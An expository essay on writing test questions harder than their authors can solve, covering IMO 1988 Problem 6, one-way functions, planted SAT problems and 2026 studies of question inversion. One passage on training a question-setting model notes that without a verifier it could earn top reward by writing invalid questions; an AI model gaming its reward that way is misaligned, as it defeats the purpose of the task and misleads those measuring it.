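# Can Experts Write Test Questions Harder Than They Can Solve Themselves?

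## What would it mean for a question to be harder than its author?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of closed-ended questions, which have one short answer, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A program grades each response by matching it against the answer key, which is the answer the question's author recorded as correct. Most authors are experts in the subject and know the answers because they can work them out. This worked well enough while the experts were ahead of the systems, but the best systems now answer most of these questions correctly. When every strong system scores close to the top, the benchmark no longer separates the better from the worse, a state researchers call saturation. It would help if experts could write questions harder than the ones they can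 solve. Something like this has happened in school mathematics competitions, including a famous case from 1988, though the idea sounds close to a contradiction.

### Problem 6

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for pre-university students. Countries submit problems, a committee draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks six for the paper. In 1988, contestants were given three problems a day and four and a half hours each day to solve them. The last problem, submitted by West Germany, concerned positive whole numbers a and b for which a² + b² is an exact multiple of ab + 1. Contestants had to prove that the quotient, (a² + b²)/(ab + 1), is always a perfect square. The claim does not apply to most pairs, because the division leaves a remainder, but 30 and 8 give 964/241 = 4, which is 2².

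*The Infamous Question 6* (Hu, 2026), a student essay that cites Arthur Engel's book *Problem-Solving Strategies* (1998), recounts that nobody on the Australian problem committee could solve the problem, and that the committee then sent it to four of the country's most renowned number theorists, who also failed after six hours. In Engel's version, the committee passed the problem to the jury with a double asterisk, its mark for a problem that might be too hard to set. Engel's book came out ten years after the event, so the details deserve a little caution. But David Monk, who led the British team, called the problem "extremely difficult, but very interesting" in a report from September 1988, now on the IMO Register.

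The marks support Monk's claim. The IMO officially counted 268 students from 49 countries, and their points on Problem 6 in its table of results by country add up to 170, an average of 0.63 out of 7. Eleven students had full marks, and the other 257 averaged about a third of a point each. The Soviet team, which came first overall, had perfect scores on three of the other problems but only 17 out of 42 on this one. Terence Tao, later one of the most celebrated mathematicians of his generation, scored 1 out of 7 on it and still won a gold medal. Emanouil Atanassov of Bulgaria won that year's only special prize for his solution to the problem.

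The proof fits on a page. Suppose that some pairs give a quotient k that is not a perfect square, and among all the pairs with that k choose the one with the smallest sum a + b, calling the larger number a. The condition is then a quadratic equation in a:

a² − kba + (b² − k) = 0

The quadratic's two roots add up to kb and multiply to b² − k. If a is one root, the other is a′ = kb − a, which is a whole number. It also equals (b² − k)/a, which is smaller than a and cannot be zero because k is not a square. It cannot be negative either, because then a′b + 1 would be zero or less while a′² + b² is positive, so their quotient could not be the positive number k. Therefore a′ and b form another valid pair with the same k and a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of a and b as the pair with the smallest sum.

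The pair 30 and 8, for which k is 4, shows how the mechanism works when k is a square. The second root is 4 × 8 − 30 = 2, so 30 and 8 lead down to 8 and 2. The next step gives 4 × 2 − 8 = 0. When one number in the pair is zero, the quotient is the square of the other, here 2².

Competitors now call this move Vieta jumping. Hu writes that the solution essentially required inventing a new technique, but also that the principle was centuries old, citing Andrei Markov's 1879 work, which uses the same move to generate solutions of x² + y² + z² = 3xyz. The second remark seems closer to the truth, because the technique existed and people lacked only the idea of using it here. Since 1988 it has become standard in olympiad training, and Hu lists a 2007 olympiad problem that can be solved with it. A well-trained student today would probably find Problem 6 much easier than four eminent number theorists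 reportedly did.

### Solving, knowing and checking

Three abilities that usually go together were separate in the case of Problem 6: solving a question cold, knowing its answer, and checking an answer once somebody has produced it. A cold solver has only the question's text, without the author's notes, route or hindsight. The committee, the number theorists and the contestants were all in that position. Everybody who sat Problem 6 knew the answer, because the exam paper included the statement they had to prove. Anyone comfortable with school algebra can follow the proof above line by line, including many people who would never have found it.

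Olympiads depend on this gap between solving and checking. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes how the coordinators, who grade the scripts with the team leaders, work from a marking scheme that exists before the exam and fixes how many points typical kinds of progress earn. A grader with such a scheme does not have to be able to solve the problem in four and a half hours.

A closed-ended question can be easier than the proof problem it came from, because the grading program checks only the final answer. Suppose an author turns Problem 6 into one: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 can the quotient equal? The answer is ten, the squares 1, 4, 9, ..., 100. A short program that tries every pair of numbers up to 1,000 finds all ten and nothing else in that range. Somebody who runs it will get the right answer without knowing why it is right, and will receive the same credit as somebody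 who found the proof. This removes most of what made the olympiad problem hard. An author who knows a deep theorem therefore still has to write a question whose short answer people who don't know the theorem can't find.

### What the author has and the solver lacks

A question is harder than its author if the author would fail to solve it when seeing it for the first time, even with a fair amount of time. Nobody can test this directly, because authors cannot unlearn their own solutions. The nearest substitute is to give the question to other people of about the same ability. That is more or less what happened in Australia, where the people who failed were presumably at least as strong as the proposer. Their failure is decent evidence that a question with a one-page solution can stop very able people for six hours. It doesn't show how the proposer would have done in their place, and all of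 them might have solved it given a week.

In *Observations*, a diary of the 2011 olympiad in the Netherlands, Geoff Smith describes a problem about a rotating line that he had designed in May 2010. He tried it on a few trusted olympiad experts in Britain, and none of them solved it. The shortlist still placed it where an easy or fairly easy combinatorics problem would go. The jury chose it, by 47 votes to 46, as a problem of medium difficulty, and only one member of the British team solved it in the exam. The people who ranked it for the shortlist probably thought it was easier because they had the solution in front of them, though the testers may also have spent less time on it than a contestant would. The rating guide *MOHS hardness* warns that "you have no idea how hard a problem is until you either solve it" or see, when time is up, who else did.

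Authors have four advantages over cold solvers. They don't have to search for a solution, because they already know which of the many possible routes works. They have months to think. Smith had fourteen between designing the problem and seeing it on the shortlist, while the contestants had a few hours for it and two other problems. Authors may also have private information, such as an unpublished computation or a new theorem. The questions in First Proof, for example, came from the unpublished research of the mathematicians who set them. Finally, authors can pool their knowledge, so that one question draws on two specialisms that few solvers combine.

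Some of these advantages are more legitimate than others. Hindsight and time let an author write a question that is hard for anyone who has to start from its text. Private information is a more doubtful advantage, because the question may become easy once the solver has that information too.

Pooling questions from many experts raises a different problem, since it can put a test far beyond any one person even when every question is within its author's reach. Suppose a hundred specialists each write one question in their own field that they could answer without preparation, but none of them could answer more than five of the hundred. There was a small case of this in the 1988 paper. Atanassov got full marks on Problem 6 but scored nothing on Problem 3, a British contribution that Monk counted as the second hardest by the number of perfect scores.

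This kind of breadth is a real obstacle for a person, who has time to master one or two fields, but a much weaker one for an AI system trained on all of them. If the system can match each specialist in their own field, it can answer the whole test, and adding questions from more specialists makes the test longer but no harder for the system.

### The classic recipe

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, described how people had usually built tests of reasoning in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* The tasks are text only, the output is easy to grade, an expert can do each task within several hours, and experts do better than AI systems. Many ambitious tests fit this description, including FrontierMath, whose problems often take expert mathematicians multiple hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*.

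Epoch calls the recipe obsolete because AI systems have caught up with many of the tests people built with it. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed difficult for AI systems for a remarkably long time and is now clearly saturated. Epoch says the same has happened to many of the classic benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding.

Epoch proposes giving up at least one ingredient. Test makers can add pictures. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems in which step of the manual each part first appears, the top models scored around 40%. Test makers can also set much longer tasks, or have human judges mark work that a program cannot grade, as the official judges did with AI solutions at the 2025 olympiad. Or they can ask for things no human expert has managed, provided a program can still test the result.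 All of this takes more time and money than the old way, as Epoch concedes, and that is a large part of why the old way remains attractive.

Question writers can choose to make a question text-only and easy to grade, but they can't choose whether experts are better than machines, and that has been changing quickly. In many fields, experts who write only questions they can solve are now writing questions that the best systems can solve too. If they want to keep using short text questions that a program can grade, the difficulty has to come from something other than their own skill at solving.

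### Why nobody answers

A low score does not prove that an author has managed this. When nobody answers a question correctly, there are three possible reasons.

The question may be genuinely difficult, meaning that it stays hard when the solver has the relevant sources and the answer key is right. Problem 6 in 1988 is a fair example. Markov's paper had been in print for over a century and four of those who failed were professional number theorists, so more sources would hardly have helped them. A hint to treat the condition as a quadratic and look at its other root would have helped, because it gives away most of the solution. Such a hint contains work the solver is meant to do, which an ordinary source does not, though the distinction is harder to draw when a source contains the argument the question calls for.

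A question may instead be merely obscure, meaning that it is hard only until someone supplies the right fact or source. For example, almost nobody could say from memory how many points Kuwait's team scored on Problem 6 of the 1988 IMO, but finding the answer, 6, takes a few seconds with the IMO's results table open.

Solvers may also fail a question because its answer key is wrong. In the closed-ended version of Problem 6, the author might forget the pair 1 and 1, whose quotient is 1, and record nine as the answer instead of ten. Every solver who did the work correctly would then get a zero, and the scores would look like those for a very hard question. These reasons can also coincide. The IMO's table carries a notice that its results may include mistakes, so the question about Kuwait could be obscure and also have a wrong key.

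A low score alone cannot show whether a question is hard, is obscure, or has a wrong answer key, but two further tests can help. If solvers succeed as soon as they have the source, the question was obscure. If independent experts work through the author's solution and reach a different answer, the key may be wrong. Both tests take expert time, and the second is awkward when only the author understands the solution.

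Authors who try to write questions harder than they can solve mostly use four tactics. They work backward from a result they already know, chain several results into one question, hide the answer in sources that few people read, or draw on their own unpublished research. Each tactic can lower an AI system's score, but it needs to be determined whether the cause is genuine difficulty, obscurity, or a wrong answer key that nobody else can check.

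## How can someone know an answer they could not have found?

Working backward from a known answer is the tactic that computer scientists understand best, because much of cryptography depends on it. For example, multiplying the primes 7,919 and 104,729 takes one step and gives 829,348,951. The simplest way to recover the two primes from the product is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until a division comes out exactly. That takes 1,000 divisions, because 7,919 is the 1,000th prime. The person who set the question knows the answer because they chose the primes first, and they may be no better at factoring than the person trying to answer it.

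### Two primes and a time capsule

A computer does 1,000 divisions in an instant, but the gap between checking an answer and finding it widens quickly as the primes grow. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses primes of 1,000 digits each. Anyone can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying, but finding the pair is practically impossible. More than 10⁹⁹⁶ primes have 1,000 digits or fewer, so nobody can try them in turn, and the faster published methods are still far too slow. RSA Laboratories began publishing products of two primes as a public challenge in 1991. Researchers factored a 250-digit one in 2020, and the longest on the list has 617 digits.

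A puzzle that Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, made for a time capsule in April 1999 is also based on factoring. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) explains that the puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number t, and publishes n and t. The solver starts with 2 and squares repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work.

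The creator has a shortcut. The remainders that powers of 2 leave on division by n repeat in a cycle, and anyone who knows p and q can work out that (p − 1)(q − 1) steps complete a whole number of cycles. Take p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, so that n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the creator can compute 2⁴ instead and also gets 16. With numbers this small, the solver would notice the repetition after five steps, but with a large n it normally takes far too many steps to find.

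Rivest's real puzzle takes about 80 trillion squarings to solve, but someone who knows the two primes needs only a few thousand. *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), a page from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that a self-taught Belgian programmer named Bernard Fabrot solved it after three and a half years of computing, 15 years earlier than MIT's scientists expected. In a talk that year, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest gave the computing time as three years and three months and the solution date as 15 April 2019. The solution surprised Rivest, who had not known that anyone was working on the puzzle. A second team, led by the technology executive Simon Peffers, was also close to finishing.

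Rivest's mistaken forecast is in the same talk. He assumed that a solver would manage 94.6 billion squarings in the first year, or about 3,000 a second. At that speed the whole job would take more than 800 years, so the design counted on solvers moving to faster machines over time. Fabrot's program averaged more than 700,000 squarings a second. Rivest knew the answer from the start, but the puzzle was solved 15 years sooner than he expected, even though he had designed it so that its difficulty would be easy to calculate. Someone writing an ordinary exam question has much less information for judging its difficulty.

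### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

Multiplying large primes is the standard example of what researchers believe to be a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. In the definition, someone picks an input x at random, computes f(x), and gives the solver the result and a full description of f. The function is one-way if no fast method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same result.

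Under this definition, the solver may know everything about how the author built the question except x itself, so the difficulty does not depend on keeping the method secret. Several inputs can share one output, and the solver succeeds by finding any of them. An author who keeps only the original x as the answer key might therefore mark a correct response wrong. It is safer to use a checker, a program that tests a proposed answer without needing to know the answer in advance. Here, the checker runs f on the solver's answer and compares the result with f(x).

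Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes what would follow in either case, using a teacher and a pupil as the test case. The pupil is Carl Friedrich Gauss, who according to a well-known story astonished his class by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with revenge and tries to invent problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to present the answer to the class afterwards, so he has to pick problems with short answers that the class can check quickly.

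Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. Those that a computer can also solve quickly form the class P. It is still unknown whether the two classes are the same, a question called P versus NP. Impagliazzo distinguished five possible worlds, depending on the answer to that question and a few related ones.

In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something effectively equivalent is true. Grouse cannot pose a hard problem, because any procedure that lets the class recognise a correct answer also gives Gauss an automatic way to find one. A computer could likewise find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof out.

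In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but the typical problem is easy and the exceptions are hard to find. Grouse might have to search for a week to stump Gauss for a day, and for a year to stump him for a month. Grouse could presumably use the extra time to work out the answers too, but his only advantage over Gauss would be the time he had spent.

Impagliazzo noticed that even in this world, problems can become too hard to solve. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem took a day to invent, it takes two more to solve, so three days have gone into the second problem and solving it will take six. The time roughly triples with every round, and after a few rounds nobody, including Grouse, can solve the next problem.

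In Pessiland, which Impagliazzo thought the worst of the five worlds, typical problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either, so he has no answers to show the class. Impagliazzo showed that choosing the answer first, as in the factoring question, would not help him. Suppose Grouse has a program that turns random digits into a problem together with its answer. Gauss can study the program too. Since there are no one-way functions, he can work back from the problem to random digits that would have produced it, run the program on those digits, and read off an answer.

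In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. Grouse can pick an input x, compute y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and ask Gauss for any input that gives y. Gauss can't find one, but Grouse already knows x, and the class can check it by running f once. Grouse can set problems that Gauss can't solve in both Pessiland and Minicrypt, but only in Minicrypt does he also know the answers. Together with the argument about Pessiland, this means that fast methods for generating hard questions with known answers exist exactly when one-way functions do.

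The last world, Cryptomania, adds public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret while everyone listens. Grouse and a favourite pupil could settle on a problem by talking aloud in class, and both would know the answer while Gauss, who heard every word, would not. A test author who can keep an answer key private does not need public-key cryptography, so Minicrypt is enough.

Expert question writers face a problem similar to Grouse's in Pessiland. A mathematician can always ask for the solution to an open problem, which will certainly be hard, but there will be no answer key, so the question is usable only if there is a way to check answers without one. Writers are better off in Grouse's position in Minicrypt, where they already have an answer that came from running a process forward.

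### Planting an answer

Choosing the answer first does not guarantee that the question will be hard. Computer scientists learned this from satisfiability problems, in which a program must set many variables to true or false so that every condition on a long list is met. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition names a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its named value. A typical condition is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

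Researchers wanted hard 3-SAT problems that were sure to have a solution, so that when a program found none, they would know the program had failed. When conditions are chosen at random, a solution almost certainly exists if there are fewer than about 4.27 conditions per variable, and almost certainly doesn't if there are more. The hardest problems lie near that boundary. The obvious way to guarantee a solution is to plant one, which means choosing the answer first and building the question around it. For 3-SAT, the author chooses a value for every variable, generates random conditions, and throws away each one that those values violate.

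Discarding the conditions that the hidden answer violates gives away information about that answer. Suppose the hidden answer makes a, b and c all true. There are eight possible conditions that name a value for each of the three variables, and together they name "true" 12 times and "false" 12 times. The hidden answer violates only "a is false, or b is false, or c is false". Without that condition, the remaining seven name "true" 12 times and "false" 9 times. As Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, the values named in the conditions therefore agree with the hidden answer 4/7 of the time.

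A solver can set each variable to the value that appears more often in the conditions. Near the hard boundary, where a variable appears in about 13 conditions, this gives the right value for roughly 70 per cent of variables. When a variable appears in 130 conditions, the method is right well over 90 per cent of the time, and a program can correct the rest.

Purely random problems contain no such hint. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore ran the same programs on problems with and without a planted answer, and found that how much the planting helped depended on the program. One leading program, zChaff, needed between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer branching steps when there was a planted answer. Another, Satz, gained almost nothing, because it always tries "false" before "true" regardless of the conditions.

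The three researchers then tried hiding two answers, the chosen one and its opposite, and rejecting any condition that either would violate. Of the eight conditions on a, b and c, six survive, and "true" and "false" appear equally often in them. The problems were now almost as hard for zChaff as random ones with no solution. But a program called WalkSAT, which starts from a guess and changes one variable at a time, still solved them in manageable time. Once a few variables happen to lean toward one of the two answers, their neighbours tend to do the same.

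Jia and colleagues went back to one hidden answer and changed how often each kind of condition appears. They gave a condition the weight w if one of its three named values matches the hidden answer, w² if two match, and w³ if all three do. Three of the seven permitted conditions have one match, three have two, and one has three. The matches add up to 3w + 6w² + 3w³ and the mismatches to 6w + 3w². They balance when

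w² + w = 1

which gives w = 0.618, the golden ratio's reciprocal. With this weight a vote among the conditions tells the solver nothing. A smaller w makes the conditions point away from the hidden answer, and Jia and colleagues called such problems deceptive. At w = 0.4, with more than about five conditions per variable, WalkSAT could not realistically solve problems with only 200 variables.

Balancing the votes removes one trace, but there could be others that nobody has thought to look for. Ideally, a planted problem would look like a random one in every respect. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) describes a class of problems where this is possible and calls the method quiet planting. The main example is colouring a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. The author colours the points at random and then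 draws random links, but only between points of different colours. No colour is favoured, so the links carry no vote. Up to a certain density of links, the planted networks are statistically the same as random ones, so a solver cannot tell that somebody put an answer in.

As links are added, the planted colouring stays hidden for a while, even after random networks have become impossible to colour. In that range, Krzakala and Zdeborová could not find solutions in a reasonable time with any of the best programs they tried. Once the average number of links per point passes (k − 1)², where k is the number of colours, a standard method finds the hidden colouring without help. For five colours, that limit is 16. For three colours there is no hard range, so planted problems of that type are easy at every density.

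Their method did not cover satisfiability, because of the uneven votes. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, extended it by adjusting the weights, much as Jia and colleagues had done. They also found that simulated annealing, a general search method, easily solves Jia and colleagues' balanced problems at w = 0.618. Jia and colleagues had tested these problems on three other kinds of program, and the results suggested that they were very hard. Above about 2.99 conditions per variable, simulated annealing drifts toward the planted answer. Below that, there are so few conditions that it quickly finds some other solution.

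Other weights do produce hard problems. When each condition names four variables, even the simple balanced weighting does so at between 9.93 and 10.91 conditions per variable. Random problems in that range have no solutions, so a planted problem's only solutions are the planted answer and others related to it, and the usual search methods cannot find them. Krzakala and colleagues described these and their best 3-SAT problems as the hardest known with a guaranteed solution. They did not claim that every possible method would fail, and most of their results rely on statistical physics techniques that lack full proofs.

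They also gave an example of what can go wrong, in which one extreme choice of weights turns the problem into a system of linear equations. That defeats programs that search step by step, but a student who recognises the equations can solve them by ordinary elimination. Similarly, a question writer who works backward may leave a trace of the answer in the question, and testing the question on a few solvers may not reveal it.

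### Where the theory stops

All of this depends on one-way functions, but benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that mathematicians have proved basically no problem to be both easy to pose and hard to solve in the sense that cryptography needs. Such a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which no one has managed to do. In 1995 Impagliazzo attributed confidence that factoring is hard to "our ignorance of any good method" after more than twenty years of intense research, and he pointed out that the methods had improved greatly over those years. Peter Shor had also recently shown that a quantum computer could factor quickly.

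Events in 2026 seem to justify that caution. In July, Anthropic researchers reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that they had used an AI model to find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a version of the widely used cipher AES with fewer than its full number of rounds. Neither result affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it.

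On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. So if an author had built a question on one of these algorithms ten years ago, there would already have been a shortcut to the answer, even though everybody would have thought the question was hard.

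This does not remove Grouse's advantage altogether. Even if all public-key cryptography failed, he would only have moved from Cryptomania to Minicrypt, where he can still beat Gauss. He needs just one function that remains hard to invert, but he could no longer be sure which one that is.

Another drawback of hard questions with exact checks is that companies may find it easier to train AI systems to answer them. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) notes that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a proposed diet takes a sentence to state and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a competition problem. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the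 easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

If this law is right, an author who makes a question easy to grade also makes it good training material. Factoring has four of the five properties that Wei says make a task suitable for training: the correct answer is indisputable, and checks are fast, easy to repeat and free of error. It lacks the fifth, a score that rises as a response gets better, since a number one digit away from a true factor is wrong. Wei notes that trainers can often get around this by averaging over many questions, some of which the system gets right. Averaging doesn't help when the system gets none of them right, and the law applies only to tasks that are possible to solve.

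More basically, questions like these would be a poor test of expertise. Every system would score full marks on 9-digit products and zero on 2,000-digit products, so neither benchmark would separate the good systems from the bad. Scores would spread out at sizes in between, but mostly because of differences in computing power and factoring software. They wouldn't show whether a system can reason about biology, or even about most of mathematics.

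The theory of one-way functions concerns families of problems that an author can generate at any size, where the typical member is hard for every fast method. But an expert usually writes one question at a time and hopes that answering it takes an idea the solver hasn't had. Problem 6 of the 1988 olympiad was such a question until Vieta jumping became standard training. A one-way function has to stay hard even when the solver knows exactly how the author made the question, and no theorem guarantees this for a question that depends on an idea. When a mathematician reverses a solved problem, so that something once given becomes the thing to find, the new version may or may not be harder, and the only way to find out is to give it to solvers.

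## Does working backward from a known result make a question harder?

In answer inversion, the writer reverses a problem by removing part of it and asking for that part, so the writer always has the answer key. In 2026 several research groups gave AI systems problems reversed in this way, with mixed results. The new question's difficulty depends on what the writer removes and how much the wording still reveals about how to solve it.

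### A derivative turned around

The writer starts with something known, such as a theorem, an object or a number, and works out a consequence. The writer then states the consequence without the steps in between and asks for the starting point. Before using the question, the writer has to check that nothing else fits the description and that the wording doesn't give the answer away.

Calculus offers a clean example. Start with the function

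F(x) = (x − arctan x)/(1 + x²)

The rules from a first calculus course give its derivative in a few lines:

f(x) = (2x arctan x − x²)/(1 + x²)²

The writer throws those lines away, prints f, and asks for an antiderivative, which is a function whose derivative is f. Differentiating is routine because there is a rule for every way of combining standard functions. Integrating a product or a quotient has no such rule, and some short formulas, such as e^(x²), have no antiderivative in terms of standard functions. A writer who made up f directly might choose one of these, whereas starting from F guarantees that the question has an answer.

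The question has more than one correct answer, though, because adding a constant to F leaves the derivative unchanged. The same function can also be written in several forms. A checker can handle both problems by differentiating whatever the solver submits and comparing the result with f. Alternatively, the question can ask for a single number, such as the area under the graph of f between 0 and 1. This is F(1) − F(0) = (4 − π)/8, or about 0.107, and a program can match it against an answer key. But a solver can then get the answer without finding F, by having a computer slice the area into thin strips and add them up.

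### Training a model to set integrals

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained an AI model to write questions like this one, which is among their examples. The model, called the setter, writes a function F and its derivative f. The algebra program SymPy then differentiates F and rejects the pair if the result isn't f. A solver sees only f and tries ten times to integrate it. If the pair is valid, the setter's reward is the share of attempts that fail. If it is invalid, the reward is zero.

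Without the verifier, the setter could earn the highest reward by writing nonsense, since nobody gets a question right when its key is wrong. This was a real danger, since only 30.6 per cent of the setter's pairs were valid at the start of training. After 50 steps, 65.2 per cent were valid, but the solver's success rate on the valid questions had risen from 36.2 to 42.0 per cent. The valid questions then got harder, and by step 200 the solver got 17.6 per cent of them right.

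The setter and the solver both began as the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, so this experiment comes close to testing whether an author can write questions that it couldn't solve. By the third round of training, 8.7 per cent of the setter's output was valid questions that the solver got wrong in all ten attempts. The hardest questions were also challenging for larger models in the same family, up to eight times the size. A rival method, R-Zero, cannot keep such questions because it uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key, so at least one attempt always matches the key.

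Training on the generated questions also raised the solver's score on competition-level integrals from 28.8 to 51.0 per cent. The benefit was much smaller in general mathematics, where no program can check every answer, so Lai and colleagues had to use an AI judge. There the solver scored 69.0 per cent, against 67.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning without the generated questions.

Some of the added difficulty comes from length. The average valid expression grew from 24 to 44 symbols and operations over the three rounds. The base model failed every sampled attempt at one question that started from the function 3e^∛x(x^(2/3) − 2∛x + 2). The setter multiplied this function by log x and differentiated the product. The question still contains the three terms from the product rule, one for each factor of the answer, so a student who recognises the pattern can more or less read off the answer.

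The setter missed a chance to make the question better. Two of the three terms combine into e^∛x log x, which leaves

e^∛x log x + (3e^∛x/x)(x^(2/3) − 2∛x + 2)

Students normally integrate a sum one term at a time, but that fails here because the sum has an antiderivative in standard functions and neither term does. The shorter version doesn't show the route to the answer, so finding it takes an idea. But this difficulty only affects people working by hand. Robert Risch published a procedure in 1969 that can in principle find such an antiderivative whenever one exists, so integration is a poor candidate for a one-way function.

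### Hiding a number in a word problem

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated inversion for ordinary mathematics problems. Its program masks a randomly chosen number in the problem, adds the old answer as a known fact, and asks for the masked number. The result usually reads badly, with two questions in one, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites it as a natural problem.

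The same model then serves as verifier and tries to solve the rewritten problem. It outputs an answer, a statement that there is no unique answer, or a warning that the text leaks the answer. The program keeps the problem only if the verifier's answer equals the masked number. Otherwise it tries again.

One problem that failed asks in how many ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of the 3 people Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may sit together. The answer is 144. If the program masks the 3, the solver can recover it by counting the names. Zhao and colleagues give this as an example of a leak that has nothing to do with numbers.

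They inverted questions from six test sets. GSM8K has school word problems, and MGSM has problems of that kind in 11 languages. MATH-500 has competition problems, and AgentCoMa mixes arithmetic with common sense. The other two are the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, a hard American competition. That produced 1,528 reversed questions. Twenty open models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, answered the original and the reversed version of each question ten times. These are the average scores of four of them, in per cent, before and after inversion:

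| Test set | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6 → 96.5 | 84.1 → 84.7 | 93.5 → 93.8 | 86.5 → 81.8 |
| MGSM | 84.2 → 87.4 | 84.2 → 87.0 | 85.3 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 57.9 |
| MATH-500 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 62.2 → 64.5 | 74.2 → 71.4 | 50.4 → 54.1 |
| AgentCoMa | 75.0 → 60.5 | 74.9 → 61.9 | 49.9 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 42.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 40.0 → 31.8 | 20.7 → 33.2 | 8.2 → 4.3 |
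| AIME 2025 | 41.8 → 28.9 | 32.1 → 22.9 | 14.3 → 46.4 | 1.1 → 23.2 |

With 20 models and six test sets, there are 120 such comparisons. Scores fell in 62, rose in 56 and stayed the same in two, about what one would expect if inversion had no average effect on difficulty.

The AIME results are the most uneven. On the 2025 exam, the three models with the best original scores all got worse, while several that had scored close to zero improved a lot. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is partly noise, because only 28 questions remained from each exam and the weak models had such low original scores. Guessing may also contribute, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but the numbers in a problem's text are often small. A model that can't solve the problem therefore has a better chance of guessing a masked number.

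On MATH-500, many models failed questions they had solved before inversion and solved others they had failed, so inversion changed which problems a model could solve more than how many. Models from the same family also tended to lose more of the same questions. The overlap between two models' sets of newly failed questions averaged 0.38 within a family and 0.18 across families, where 1 would mean identical sets. If the reversed questions were simply harder, different families should have failed much the same ones. Shared training data is a plausible cause of the overlap within families, though Zhao and colleagues couldn't inspect that data.

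Some failures seem to come from remembering the original problem. Models gave the original problem's answer on between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent of the reversed questions, and generally did so more often on older test sets, which they have had more chances to see in training. In one case, the model correctly worked out −1, decided that a number of feet couldn't be negative, and changed its response to 20, the answer to the original problem.

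Inversion therefore seems useful for testing whether a model understands a problem or has only learned to produce its answer. It caught many failures missed by a method that only swaps the numbers in a problem. Inverted problems also make decent training material. Zhao and colleagues trained four small models on 1,000 school problems plus their inversions, and in 17 of 24 comparisons these models did better than ones trained on each original problem twice.

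But ReverseMath keeps a reversed problem only if Gemini 3 Flash solves it, so it cannot produce a question that Gemini 3 Flash can't solve. Although the masked number is known from the start, it can't be used to confirm that the problem is sound, because a wrong response from the verifier could mean that the problem is either flawed or hard. Lai and colleagues avoided this limit with integrals, because SymPy can check an antiderivative even when it can't find one.

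### Several answers, leaked answers and short cuts

Language models often write a question that doesn't have the answer they were aiming for. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models an answer and asked each for a matching question. The prompt, printed in the paper's 2024 version, said that no other answer should be possible and that the question must not contain the answer. When the answer was a number, the models were much worse at writing questions than at answering them. Often a model wrote a question whose true answer was something else, then answered it correctly when given the question again, so it had the knowledge to catch the mistake. BrowseComp, a web-search test, also works backward from facts to questions and has the same problem of ruling out other answers.

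A question that asks for an object instead of a number will almost certainly have more than one correct answer. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses six strategies to make mathematics and programming questions repeatedly harder. One of them, "Inverse & Constructive", tells the model to ask for an input that would produce a given result, instead of asking for the result of a process. They recommend it for problems with a well-defined procedure to reverse, and advise against it when the hard part of the original problem is already to construct something.

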